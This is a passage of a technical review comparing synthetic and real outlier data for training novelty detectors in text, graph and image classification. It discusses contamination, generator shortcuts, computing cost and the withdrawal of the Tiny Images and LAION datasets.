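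The second detector rejected every Python problem at the usual threshold, although it had never trained on any. It apparently learned something from the math outliers that also applied to code. Each added kind of outlier narrowed the gap in FPR95 between synthetic and real outliers, which supports the view that the range of outliers covered matters more than whether they are synthetic or real.

However, the new kinds of outlier also appeared as novelty in the test, so the third detector had trained on a version of every kind of novelty in the test. Part of the narrowing must come from this overlap. The result for Python problems does not have this weakness, but it concerns far novelty, which distance scores might have detected well without any outliers.

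### Letting the language model guess the novelty

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, did not describe the novelty to their generator. They removed one or more classes from four text datasets, which covered news topics, types of question, emotions in tweets, and relations between people or things. Their method then works as follows:

1. Give GPT-3 the names of the familiar classes and ask it to continue the list.
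2. Remove synonyms of the familiar classes. For the experiment, also remove the true name of any class held out for testing.
3. Give a smaller language model, GPT-J, one example from each familiar class and ask for a new text from one of the guessed classes.
4. Train a classifier to be less confident on the 100,000 generated texts than on familiar ones.

For the last step, they use a gentler loss than outlier exposure. If $c$ is the classifier's top probability, a familiar text $x$ and an outlier $x'$ add

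$$\max\big(0,\; c(x') - c(x)\big)$$

An outlier with a top probability of 0.6 adds nothing to the gentler loss when paired with a familiar text at 0.9, whereas outlier exposure would keep pushing the outlier toward equal probabilities. The gentler loss does less damage when a generated "outlier" belongs to a familiar class.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets. Every row except the first uses this loss.

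| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1% |
| Real text from Wikipedia | 74.1% |
| Generated without naming new classes | 77.9% |
| Generated from guessed classes | 79.4% |
| Generated from the true class name | 80.6% |
| Real examples of the novel class | 88.0% |

This comparison includes the ordinary auxiliary data missing from the experiments by Abbas and colleagues. Synthetic outliers beat the Wikipedia text by 5.3 points, but real examples of the novel class beat the synthetic outliers by 8.6. Real text was therefore both the best and the worst outlier set, depending on how closely it matched the test. With ordinary outlier exposure the order was the same, but synthetic outliers beat Wikipedia by only 1.4 points. Real examples of the novel class reached 96.7%.

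Using the true class name added only 1.2 points, which suggests that prompts written with the test in mind may not distort results very much. But the generator's guesses without it were often close. When "sadness" was the novel emotion, the generator still wrote texts about despair and disappointment. A list of familiar emotions or news topics also makes the missing ones fairly easy to guess, while news comments give a language model no similar clue to Python exercises. Abbas and colleagues also specified format and style in their prompts, not just a class name.

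Even when the generator was given the true class, real examples were 7.4 points better. Most of the gap between synthetic and real outliers in this experiment therefore comes from the texts themselves rather than from missing information about the novel class.

### Blended requests against real sentences

In an earlier comparison, *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) found an even larger advantage for synthetic outliers, though no language model wrote them. They studied digital assistants that must recognize requests they cannot handle. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each request into a vector. They made synthetic outliers by blending vectors from two different classes, much as BootOOD does, and chose the proportions at random. For real outliers, they collected about half a million sentences from reading-comprehension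 questions and from reviews of businesses and movies. With either kind of outlier, the classifier learned an extra "unknown" class.

The table shows the F1 score for the "unknown" class. This score combines the share of novel requests that the classifier labels "unknown" with the share of its "unknown" labels that are correct, and higher is better. The test data, CLINC150, has 150 types of request, and the classifier was trained on only some of them.

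| Types of request learned | Real sentences | Blended vectors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

The standard training batches contained four times as many blends as real sentences, but this probably explains little of the difference. When Zhan and colleagues varied the number of real sentences, these still helped much less than the blends did.

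A more likely explanation is that the real sentences did not resemble the novel test requests. When the classifier had learned a quarter of the request types, about three quarters of the novel test requests belonged to the other types in the same collection. Movie reviews do little to help a classifier separate a request for an account balance from a request for a transfer, whereas a blend of two requests lies close to both. The experiment therefore compares distant real outliers with nearby synthetic ones, on a test where most novel requests are close to the known types.

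The F1 score may also exaggerate the difference. It depends on the classifier's final labels, so a model that ranks novel requests correctly can still get a low score if it uses the "unknown" label too rarely. An AUROC would have shown whether this happened.

The two kinds of outlier worked best together, which suggests that they covered different regions. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, also combine them and conclude that synthetic outliers informed by the familiar data are often more useful than large amounts of unrelated text. But their experiment on the amount of data increased both kinds together, from 10 to 1,000 of each, so it cannot show which kind was more useful.

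### Choosing outliers from a graph

A language model can also select outliers instead of writing them. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, worked with graphs in which each node is a text, such as a research paper, and the links are citations or hyperlinks. A classifier learns some of the topics and must recognize nodes on the others. They tried two methods, both with GPT-4o-mini:

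- **Selection.** The language model reads 200 unlabeled nodes from the graph along with the names of the familiar topics. Any node that it thinks fits none of them becomes an outlier.
- **Writing.** The language model receives the name of each novel topic and writes ten new texts about it.

The table compares the AUROC of these methods with that of outlier exposure and GNNSafe++, which both train on real, correctly labeled novel nodes. GNNSafe++ also uses the links between nodes.

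| Graph | Best without outliers | Selected nodes | Written nodes | Outlier exposure, real nodes | GNNSafe++, real nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Citeseer | 77.6% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| PubMed | 66.3% | 89.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| Wiki-CS | 89.2% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Xu, Yao and colleagues describe their methods as comparable to training with real outliers. On AUROC, this is roughly true of the selected nodes, which beat both real-data methods on PubMed. The written nodes scored below both real-data methods on all four graphs. The gap on Wiki-CS is larger in FPR95, which was 42.5% for outlier exposure with real nodes, 77.3% for selected nodes and 72.9% for written nodes.

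The selected nodes are also real texts from the same graph as the test nodes, and the language model only labels them. In a separate check, it judged correctly whether a node was novel 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the graph. The good results show that a detector can learn from real outliers even when many of the labels are wrong, which could save human effort, but they are not evidence that generated texts can replace real ones.

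The written nodes are synthetic, but the generator received the names of the novel topics, as in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues. Even a few texts helped. On PubMed, the AUROC rose from 59.5% with no synthetic texts to 66.9% with two and 79.1% with ten. The method still relied on real novel nodes, because Xu, Yao and colleagues used a validation set in which half the nodes were novel to choose the weight of the outlier loss and decide when to stop training.

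## Realism, shortcuts and mislabeled outliers

An outlier set, whether real or synthetic, can mislead a detector in two ways. Some of its outliers may actually be familiar inputs, a problem called contamination. The outliers may also share a feature unrelated to novelty, such as the traces of an image generator, which the detector may learn as a shortcut.

### What contamination does to a detector

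Suppose a share $r$ of the outliers are familiar inputs picked at random, and $q(x)$ is the density of the genuine outliers. With as many outliers as familiar examples, the best possible detector outputs

$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{(1+r)\,p(x) + (1-r)\,q(x)}$$

This still rises whenever $p/q$ rises. Random contamination therefore makes the ideal detector less confident about familiar inputs but doesn't change the order in which the detector ranks all inputs.

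Uneven contamination does more harm. The table gives $c(x)$ for a hypothetical case with ten equally common classes, one of which is horses. The borderline novel input looks nothing like a horse and is twice as common among genuine outliers as in the familiar data.

| Outlier set | Horse | Other familiar images | Borderline novel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No familiar images | Near 1 | Near 1 | 0.33 |
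| Half familiar, from all classes equally | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Half familiar, all horses | 0.17 | Near 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the detector rates the novel input as more familiar than a horse.

Random contamination also harms real networks. In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) mixed CIFAR-100 images into the real outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. As the share of these familiar images rose from zero to 75%, the FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 64.2%. (FPR95 in this section is the share of novel images wrongly accepted.) The same type of network without outliers had an FPR95 of about 71%, so even a mostly mislabeled outlier set apparently helped.

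### How generators produce familiar content

Zheng and colleagues trace the fault to how developers usually make outlier images, which is to train a generator on familiar images and then pick outputs that seem novel. The 2018 GAN method favors images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Another method, G2D, takes images from early in the generator's training, before its outputs closely resemble the data. Either method can accept a recognizable horse as an outlier, and developers have no real novel images to check the results against.

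Stable Diffusion has a similar problem. Du and colleagues blended the vectors for two class names to get images between the classes, but the results tended to show one of the familiar classes. Training with these outliers still raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 10 points over training with none, so their conclusion that such images are ineffective for training is too strong. Adding random noise to the class-name vectors was also unreliable and tended to produce either familiar images or images far from the class.

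### An auxiliary task that tolerates wrong labels

Instead of trying to remove the mistakes, Zheng and colleagues give the classifier a second, artificial detection task in which both the "familiar" and the "novel" images come from a generator. Their method, ATOL, works as follows:

1. Adjust the generator so that input vectors far apart produce images far apart.
2. Choose one small cluster of input vectors for each class. Images from these clusters are the auxiliary familiar images, and images from the space outside the clusters are the auxiliary outliers.
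3. Train the classifier on the real images and the auxiliary familiar images with their class labels, and on the auxiliary outliers with the outlier exposure loss.
4. At the same time, pull the features of each auxiliary familiar image toward those of real images with the same label.

The clusters' positions are arbitrary, so the images labeled "horse" don't have to show horses. An auxiliary outlier may also look like a real horse. The method requires only that the two auxiliary groups don't overlap and that, after step 4, the auxiliary familiar images have nearly the same distribution of features as the real ones. If the network also separates the auxiliary groups almost perfectly, the auxiliary outliers must lie outside the region of real familiar features, whatever they look like.

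This argument applies only to the outliers used in training and doesn't guarantee anything about other novel inputs. It also fails for an outlier identical to a real photograph, because identical images have identical features.

ATOL's measured gains are large. The table compares it with the best of five earlier methods that generate outlier images. All six methods use the same generator.

| Familiar data | Best earlier method, FPR95 / AUROC | ATOL, FPR95 / AUROC |
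|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7 / 94.1% | 14.7 / 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7 / 79.0% | 55.2 / 87.2% |
| ImageNet | 72.5 / 77.7% | 51.8 / 85.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.3 points in FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is relative to a method that was not the strongest on that dataset. The gain over the strongest method is 15.5 points.

ATOL's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.5% to 87.6% when its two auxiliary groups were allowed to overlap, and to 22.3% without the alignment in step 4. So ATOL doesn't need correct labels for what the images show, but it still depends on a clean separation between the two groups.

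### Contamination in collected data

Collected images need checking too. OpenOOD cleaned a test set by removing the Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR. During testing, such images count against a detector that correctly accepts them, and if they are used as outliers in training, they teach it to reject images it should accept.

Removing familiar images from a web collection by hand takes a lot of work, so *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from a pool that still contains them, a setting known as SCOOD. Earlier methods for this setting cluster the pool together with the training images. If one familiar class dominates a cluster, they give that label to every unlabeled image in it. They treat the images in clusters without a dominant familiar class as outliers. The clusters are poor early in training, and their errors carry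 over into the next round.

The paper's own method sorts the pool by energy and leaves out the doubtful cases:

1. After a warm-up period, compute the energies of the labeled training images and use them to set two thresholds.
2. Add pool images with energy below the lower threshold to the familiar data, under the class the classifier predicts.
3. Use those with energy above the upper threshold as outliers, and discard the rest.

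This should remove many errors, but it relies on the detector's existing energy scores, even in the cases where the detector most needs improvement. A familiar object in an unusual pose may have high energy and be labeled an outlier, while a novel object that resembles a familiar one may have low energy and be labeled familiar in training.

Contamination may also explain a poor result for real outliers in the ATOL paper. With ImageNet as the familiar data, outlier exposure with real images had an FPR95 of 73.8%, no better than the 71.5% from using an ordinary classifier's largest logit. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the outliers and ImageNet's many classes, which is plausible, but they did not clean the outliers and repeat the test. On CIFAR-100, real outliers did better, with an FPR95 of 39.5% compared with 55.5% for ATOL with the same simple generator.

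### How a shortcut replaces novelty

Contamination can lead to a shortcut. If horses appear in both the training data and the outlier set, the network cannot use their content to identify which are outliers. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) warns that the network may then rely on minor statistical differences between the images instead of their meaning. In real datasets, these differences could come from the camera or image compression.

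Generated images give a detector an obvious shortcut, because it can learn to recognize that they are generated. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) trained several common classifiers to separate real images from the output of leading diffusion models. The classifiers reached extremely high accuracy with far fewer training images than the diffusion models need. Images that look real to people can therefore still carry traces that a network easily detects.

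If every familiar image is a photograph and every outlier comes from a generator, a detector can solve the training task using these traces alone. If it learned nothing else, it would separate its training data almost perfectly but have an AUROC of about 50% on real novel photographs, which have no such traces. The classifier that memorized noise in 2018 came close to this. Dream-OOD's detector did much better on real photographs, so it must have learned something about content, but we can't tell from its scores how much more it would have learned without the shortcut.

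Likewise, a detector could learn to recognize synthetic text outliers by the language model's writing style. But a detector that relied on style alone would not have detected the real movie reviews and toxic statements in the tests described earlier.

### Keeping the background and changing the object

One way to block a shortcut is to make the outliers share the familiar images' incidental features. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) does this by editing training photographs. Its method, SONA, adds noise to a photograph, for example of a barn, and uses Stable Diffusion to remove it. At each removal step, SONA compares the model's predictions with and without the word "barn". The parts of the picture where the predictions differ most depend on the class, so SONA steers them away from "barn"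 and toward another class, such as "airliner". It preserves the original content where the predictions differ least.

The table shows what each part of the method adds, with ImageNet-200 as the familiar data.

| Outliers | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Same editing over the whole picture | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| Familiar object removed | 83.7% | 93.4% |
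| New object added as well | 84.6% | 94.2% |
| Incidental features also preserved | 88.4% | 95.9% |

Preserving the incidental features gave the largest gain on near novelty. Letting the new object spread into the parts of the picture that contain those features reduced the near-novelty score from 84.6% to 82.6%.

SONA is also an exception to the pattern in which real outliers do better on near novelty. Outlier exposure with real photographs scored 84.8% on near novelty and 89.0% on far novelty. SONA scored 87.2% and 94.5% even without its added loss, which separates each outlier's features from those of its source photograph. The matching backgrounds probably explain part of the difference. A lack of suitable classes does not easily explain it, because the real outliers came from the same 800 classes whose names SONA used for its new objects.

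However, only the outliers passed through Stable Diffusion. SONA makes the background less useful as a shortcut but leaves the generator's traces available.

### Adding generated familiar images

A direct way to separate "generated" from "novel" is to include generated images among both the familiar images and the outliers. In *SIO*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023) tested the familiar half of this idea. They used StyleGAN2 to generate a million images of the familiar classes for each CIFAR dataset, then replaced 20% of the familiar images in each training batch with generated ones, keeping the number of training steps the same. They tested this with 18 detection methods, including outlier exposure with real images. The table gives the AUROC before and after the change.

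| Test | Average of 18 methods | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 86.3 → 89.0% | 88.6 → 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 92.1 → 94.1% | 97.2 → 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 76.6 → 77.2% | 78.0 → 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 80.3 → 83.7% | 83.0 → 85.4% |

The outliers here were real, so these results do not measure the generator shortcut. They show that generated familiar images can help even when there are no generated outliers to balance. If adding such images to Dream-OOD improved its results, that alone would not show that they had removed a shortcut.

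ATOL uses generated images for both the familiar examples and the outliers in its auxiliary task, so a detector cannot solve that task just by recognizing generated images. This may partly explain why ATOL works, but its published ablations do not test this because they keep the auxiliary familiar images in every version.

Generated images of familiar classes could also be used to test whether a detector relies on traces left by the generator. *Forte* (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make altered versions of familiar photographs and counted them all as novel. They were harder to detect when they stayed close to the originals. But if a classifier should recognize a dog however the picture was made, a clear generated dog should count as familiar. If a detector trained on generated outliers rejects such pictures much more often than one trained on real outliers, it is probably relying on the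 generator's traces.

### Whether photorealism helps

Du and colleagues credit Dream-OOD's advantage over VOS and NPOS partly to photorealism. They argue that complete images contain fine detail that feature vectors lack, and that realistic images are closer to the inputs a network receives in use. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also describes outlier images as better than feature-space outliers.

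On the nine test sets in the Dream-OOD paper, Dream-OOD had a lower FPR95 than NPOS on six, all of scenes or plants. NPOS had the lower FPR95 on the other three, which were house numbers and two texture sets. NPOS outliers are points in feature space and have no appearance, so an outlier does not have to look real to be useful. They also have no image artifacts, though something else might mark them as synthetic, such as combinations of features that no real image produces. NPOS and Dream-OOD also train their classifiers differently, so these results do not isolate the effect of appearance.

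ATOL gives stronger evidence, because Zheng and colleagues changed only the generator:

| Generator | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple GAN with random weights | 20.8% | 65.7% |
| Simple GAN, trained | 14.7% | 55.5% |
| StyleGAN | 13.7% | 42.6% |
| BigGAN | 8.6% | 36.7% |

A generator with random weights cannot produce recognizable objects, yet using its outliers beat the best earlier method on both datasets. More advanced generators did much better, but their images are probably both more varied and more realistic, so either difference could explain the improvement.

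In *FodFoM*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared realistic and obviously altered outliers in the same training setup. The altered ones were training photographs with the main object blurred out, and the realistic ones came from Stable Diffusion.

| Outliers | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 44.1% |
| Blurred objects | 53.3% | 35.5% |
| Stable Diffusion images | 40.9% | 36.3% |
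| Both | 35.3% | 35.0% |

On ImageNet-100, blurring worked as well as generating new images, but on CIFAR-100 it was clearly worse. This need not be due to realism. Chen and colleagues blurred only images in which the object filled less than half the frame. Objects often fill most of a CIFAR image, so there may have been fewer blurred outliers, with less background in them.

*RODEO* (2025) also argues that outliers should be realistic, as well as diverse and close to the familiar data. Its generator starts from familiar images and uses text based on their labels, which worked better than using either alone. But changing these inputs affects what the outliers show as well as how real they look. Mukhoti and colleagues generated images that were often unrecognizable, and they conclude that an image of nothing real can be very useful if it resembles the training data in the right ways.

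Synthetic outliers therefore do not need to be photorealistic, and no result here shows that photorealism alone helps. There is better evidence that sharing backgrounds and other incidental features with the familiar data helps, at least for near novelty.

### What a controlled test would hold fixed

To test for the generator shortcut, researchers could train four detectors with the same network and loss, using the same number of outliers from the same unfamiliar classes.

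| Familiar images | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | A | B |
| Real and generated | C | D |

The difference between A and C shows how much generated familiar images help when the outliers are real, an effect Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues measured. The difference between B and D includes that benefit plus any gain from blocking the shortcut. If AUROC rose by 2 points from A to C and by 5 from B to D, blocking the shortcut would account for about 3 points. This estimate would be rough, because in C the generator's traces appear only on familiar images, so the detector could learn to treat them as a sign of familiarity.

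Another option is to pass every training image, familiar or not, through the encoder and decoder of the same diffusion model, so that they all carry similar traces.

Testing the effect of photorealism would require outliers that differ in visible distortion but match in content and distance from the familiar data. Some familiar images would need the same distortion while keeping their class labels; otherwise, the detector could learn to recognize outliers by their distortion. In both experiments, the novel test images should be undistorted photographs from sources not used for training.

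## Cost, and what it means to need no auxiliary data

Synthetic outliers save the labor of collecting and cleaning real ones, which is why supporters often present them as the cheap option. But they usually take more computing than real outliers, and many of the methods depend on outside data that someone else collected.

### Computing time

Gao, He and Pu (2024), in *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, compared running times for CIFAR-100 on one V100 GPU. An ordinary classifier took 2.4 hours to train and VOS took 12.6. They listed 8.2 hours for Dream-OOD to learn a space shared by images and class names, 10.1 to generate 100,000 images and 8.5 to train with them. Their own method, Outlier Aware Learning (OAL), took 0.5 hours to generate outliers and 8.7 to train. Like Dream-OOD, OAL uses Stable Diffusion, but it generates only 300 outliers and keeps the compressed representation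 of each one instead of the finished image.

The Dream-OOD times are not comparable with the others. Gao, He and Pu copied them from Du and colleagues, who had measured them with 100 ImageNet classes on RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, a consumer model. The table lists the two sets of measurements separately.

| Method | CIFAR-100, V100 | 100 ImageNet classes, RTX 2080 Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 2.4 hours | 8.2 hours |
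| VOS | 12.6 hours | 8.2 hours |
| NPOS | Not reported | 8.4 hours |
| 2018 GAN method | Not reported | 13.4 hours |
| Dream-OOD, all stages | Not reported | 26.8 hours |
| OAL, both stages | 9.2 hours | Not reported |

VOS took five times as long as an ordinary classifier in one paper but no longer than one in the other, so its running time must depend heavily on the code and settings. Dream-OOD took 3.3 times as long as the ordinary classifier in its column and OAL took 3.8 times as long, so OAL isn't faster than Dream-OOD by that measure.

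OAL saves time mainly by generating fewer outliers. Each one took about 6 seconds, and at that rate 100,000 images would take a single GPU roughly a week. Du and colleagues needed only 0.36 seconds per image, probably because they divided the work among many GPUs.

But OAL's outliers may have contributed very little. The method also trains its classifier to imitate a larger network, and this imitation alone raised the average AUROC from 80.9% to 83.5%. The full method, with outliers, averaged 83.4% over three runs. With the outliers but without the imitation, AUROC was 80.1%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

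Training with real outliers takes little computing once someone has collected them. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their models for ten passes through the data for images and two for text. For the classifier that took 2.4 hours to train, ten extra passes would take about half an hour, assuming that its ordinary training took 100 passes and that each extra pass includes as many outliers as familiar images. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that training with outliers from the start can work better, though this would take more computing.

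Part of this advantage comes from the training schedule, not from the outliers being real. A developer could also fine-tune a finished classifier on stored Dream-OOD images, though someone would still have to generate them.

Both synthetic and real outliers are hard to use on the full ImageNet dataset. Zhang and colleagues, who trained their ImageNet models on two GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each, lacked the computing resources to run VOS or NPOS at that scale. With its original settings, VOS would have to draw 10 million vectors to get one outlier for each of the 1,000 classes. The limit depends on the computing resources available, since Tao and colleagues did train NPOS on all 1,000 classes, starting from CLIP. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* (2021) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues could not get outlier exposure, which uses real outliers, to work on full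 ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide, although it had worked on the 64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet.

### The work of removing familiar classes

Keeping familiar classes out of a real outlier set takes work. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues used WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning, to find the 203 ImageNet classes they had to remove. This was fairly easy because every ImageNet picture already has a class label. Pictures from a web search come with only the search term, which may not describe them correctly.

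*Outlier Exposure*, the code repository for a 2018 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, provides a cleaned set of 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The researchers removed images that belong to the classes of CIFAR or of Places and LSUN, two scene collections often used as test novelties. A developer with a different task would have to repeat this work, because a set without cars and horses may still contain many flowers, making it unsuitable for a flower classifier. Even careful cleaning usually misses some images of familiar classes.

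VOS and NPOS avoid this labor. Dream-OOD replaces it with computing, although someone may still have to check the generated pictures for familiar classes.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The outlier set behind many of the 2018 results is no longer officially available. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman built it by automatically downloading pictures from search engines. According to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, they used more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet as search terms. In 2020 the researchers Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the collection contained racist and misogynistic labels. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the same racial slur.

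The creators then took the collection offline for good. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they apologized and blamed the automated use of WordNet nouns. They did not think they could repair the collection, because it had 80 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, so small that people might not recognize what they showed. Checking by hand, they wrote, "will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed". They asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

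The statement gives offensive content as the reason, not privacy or copyright, but privacy was also a problem. VentureBeat reported that the collection included pictures taken up women's skirts without their consent, and Silicon Republic quotes a broader criticism of institutions that gather millions of pictures of people without asking.

Researchers kept using the collection after it was withdrawn. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*, part of a software library for novelty detection, notes that people often train with it and that copies are still online. Du and colleagues used the cleaned set of 300,000 pictures as the real data in their 2023 comparison with Dream-OOD. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed pictures with "divisive metadata" from this set, but this cannot catch an offensive picture with a harmless label. The CIFAR images also come from the withdrawn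 collection.

A developer who respects the creators' request can use another source, such as OpenImages, but can't exactly repeat the 2018 experiments. The change also matters for accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues found large differences between outlier sets in their tests.

### Licenses, private records and medicine

Even if pictures from a search engine are free to download, they belong to many people, and finding a picture online does not give anyone permission to copy it. A company that wants to train a commercial detector may therefore need to spend time checking the license of every picture, or limit itself to collections with clear terms.

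In some fields, no suitable collection of outliers exists. Du and colleagues mention healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where outlier sets are expensive to obtain. Suppose a hospital wants a chest X-ray classifier to flag diseases it wasn't trained to identify. Vacation photographs are easy to find, but the classifier could reject them because they are in color, without learning anything about disease. X-rays of other diseases from similar machines would be more useful, but they are private medical records, there may be few of them, and a specialist would have to check that none shows a disease the classifier was trained to identify.

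Feature-space methods are attractive here because they need only the X-rays the hospital already has. Stable Diffusion is a less obvious solution because it was trained on captioned web pictures, which probably include few accurate examples of rare diseases. Du and colleagues also tested Dream-OOD only on ordinary photographs. Fields that lack a good outlier set may also lack a model that can generate good outliers.

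### Two meanings of "data-free"

"Data-free" could mean that developers do not have to collect an outlier set, which is true of every method in the table below except outlier exposure. It could also mean that the detector learns nothing from data outside its training set, which is true only of the methods in the first row.

| Method | Source of outside data |
|---|---|
| VOS, NPOS and the 2018 GAN, with networks trained from scratch | None |
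| NPOS with a network that starts from CLIP | CLIP's captioned images |
| Dream-OOD, BOOD, GOOD and SONA | Stable Diffusion's captioned images |
| Outliers written by Llama 3 or GPT-3 and GPT-J | The language models' training text |
| Outlier exposure | The collected outlier set |

Du and colleagues write that Dream-OOD works with only the familiar data and its class names. The developer supplies nothing else, but the method also needs Stable Diffusion, which they say learned from five billion captioned images in a collection called LAION-5B. But five billion is roughly the size of the whole collection. Rombach and Esser's *Stable Diffusion v1-1* lists a subset with English captions, whose name gives its size as two billion, and then 170 million high-resolution pictures. Dream-OOD used version 1.4, which their *Stable Diffusion v1-4* describes as a later version trained further on another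 LAION subset.

Even the smaller figure is more than 6,000 times the 300,000 real pictures used in the comparison with Dream-OOD. That comparison was between training a detector directly on a small set of real pictures and training a generator on an enormous set, then using it to produce pictures chosen to suit the detector. Both approaches use outside data, so Dream-OOD's lower FPR95 in that comparison does not show that a detector can do without it. Outside data also affects which pictures the generator produces, because Dream-OOD picks its samples in a space built around the text encoder of CLIP, another model trained on captioned images.

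The same applies to text. Xu, Ren and Jia found that outliers from GPT-3 and GPT-J worked better than sentences from Wikipedia. But both models were trained on large amounts of text, very probably including Wikipedia. They did better because they could use that training to generate examples close to the task.

Only methods that use no outside data can test whether such data is necessary, and their results are mixed. VOS barely improved on ordinary training in the OpenOOD benchmark, while NPOS clearly helped with far novelty on ImageNet-200. So outside data is not always necessary, but the evidence for this comes from feature-space methods, not from the images Dream-OOD generates.

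Even these results involved some real novel images, because Zhang and colleagues used them to choose among versions of each trained network. For CIFAR, they used 1,000 images from 20 novel classes. A developer with no novel data could not have chosen a version this way.

### Why a public generator may still be easier to use

A supporter of generated outliers can accept all this and reply that it matters little in practice. Someone else has already collected the billions of images and paid for the training. A developer can download the model, use it without further training, and direct it toward a new task by changing a prompt or a vector. A real outlier set, by contrast, contains only what its collectors included.

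This is a good argument for convenience, and it is strongest where the generator can depict the subject but nobody has collected suitable examples, as with the unusual objects in SynOE-OD's street scenes. It is weaker for everyday photographs, because developers can download a ready-made outlier set as easily as a generator and avoid hours of image generation.

A generator can also inherit the legal and ethical problems of its training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's collection contained links to child sexual abuse images. Fortune (2023) reported that LAION took its datasets offline just before the report came out. LAION described the shutdown as a temporary measure to make sure the datasets were safe.

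Unlike the creators of Tiny Images, LAION later released a cleaned version. According to its announcement, it compared its links with lists from child-protection organizations and removed 2,236 of them, leaving about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. That is roughly one link in 2.5 million, far too few to find by looking through samples. The lists can only identify images the organizations already know about, and they don't solve other privacy problems. The Decoder notes that critics had also found pictures of patients in the original collection.

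Cleaning the collection does not change models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the Stanford researcher David Thiel called for models that could still produce abuse images to be withdrawn. Around the same time, Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from a public website, though the company said it was retiring unmaintained research models as planned. A developer who relies on a public generator may therefore lose access to it, just as users of Tiny Images lost their official source. The developer could still use images already saved, but making outliers for a new class could require a different model and more testing.
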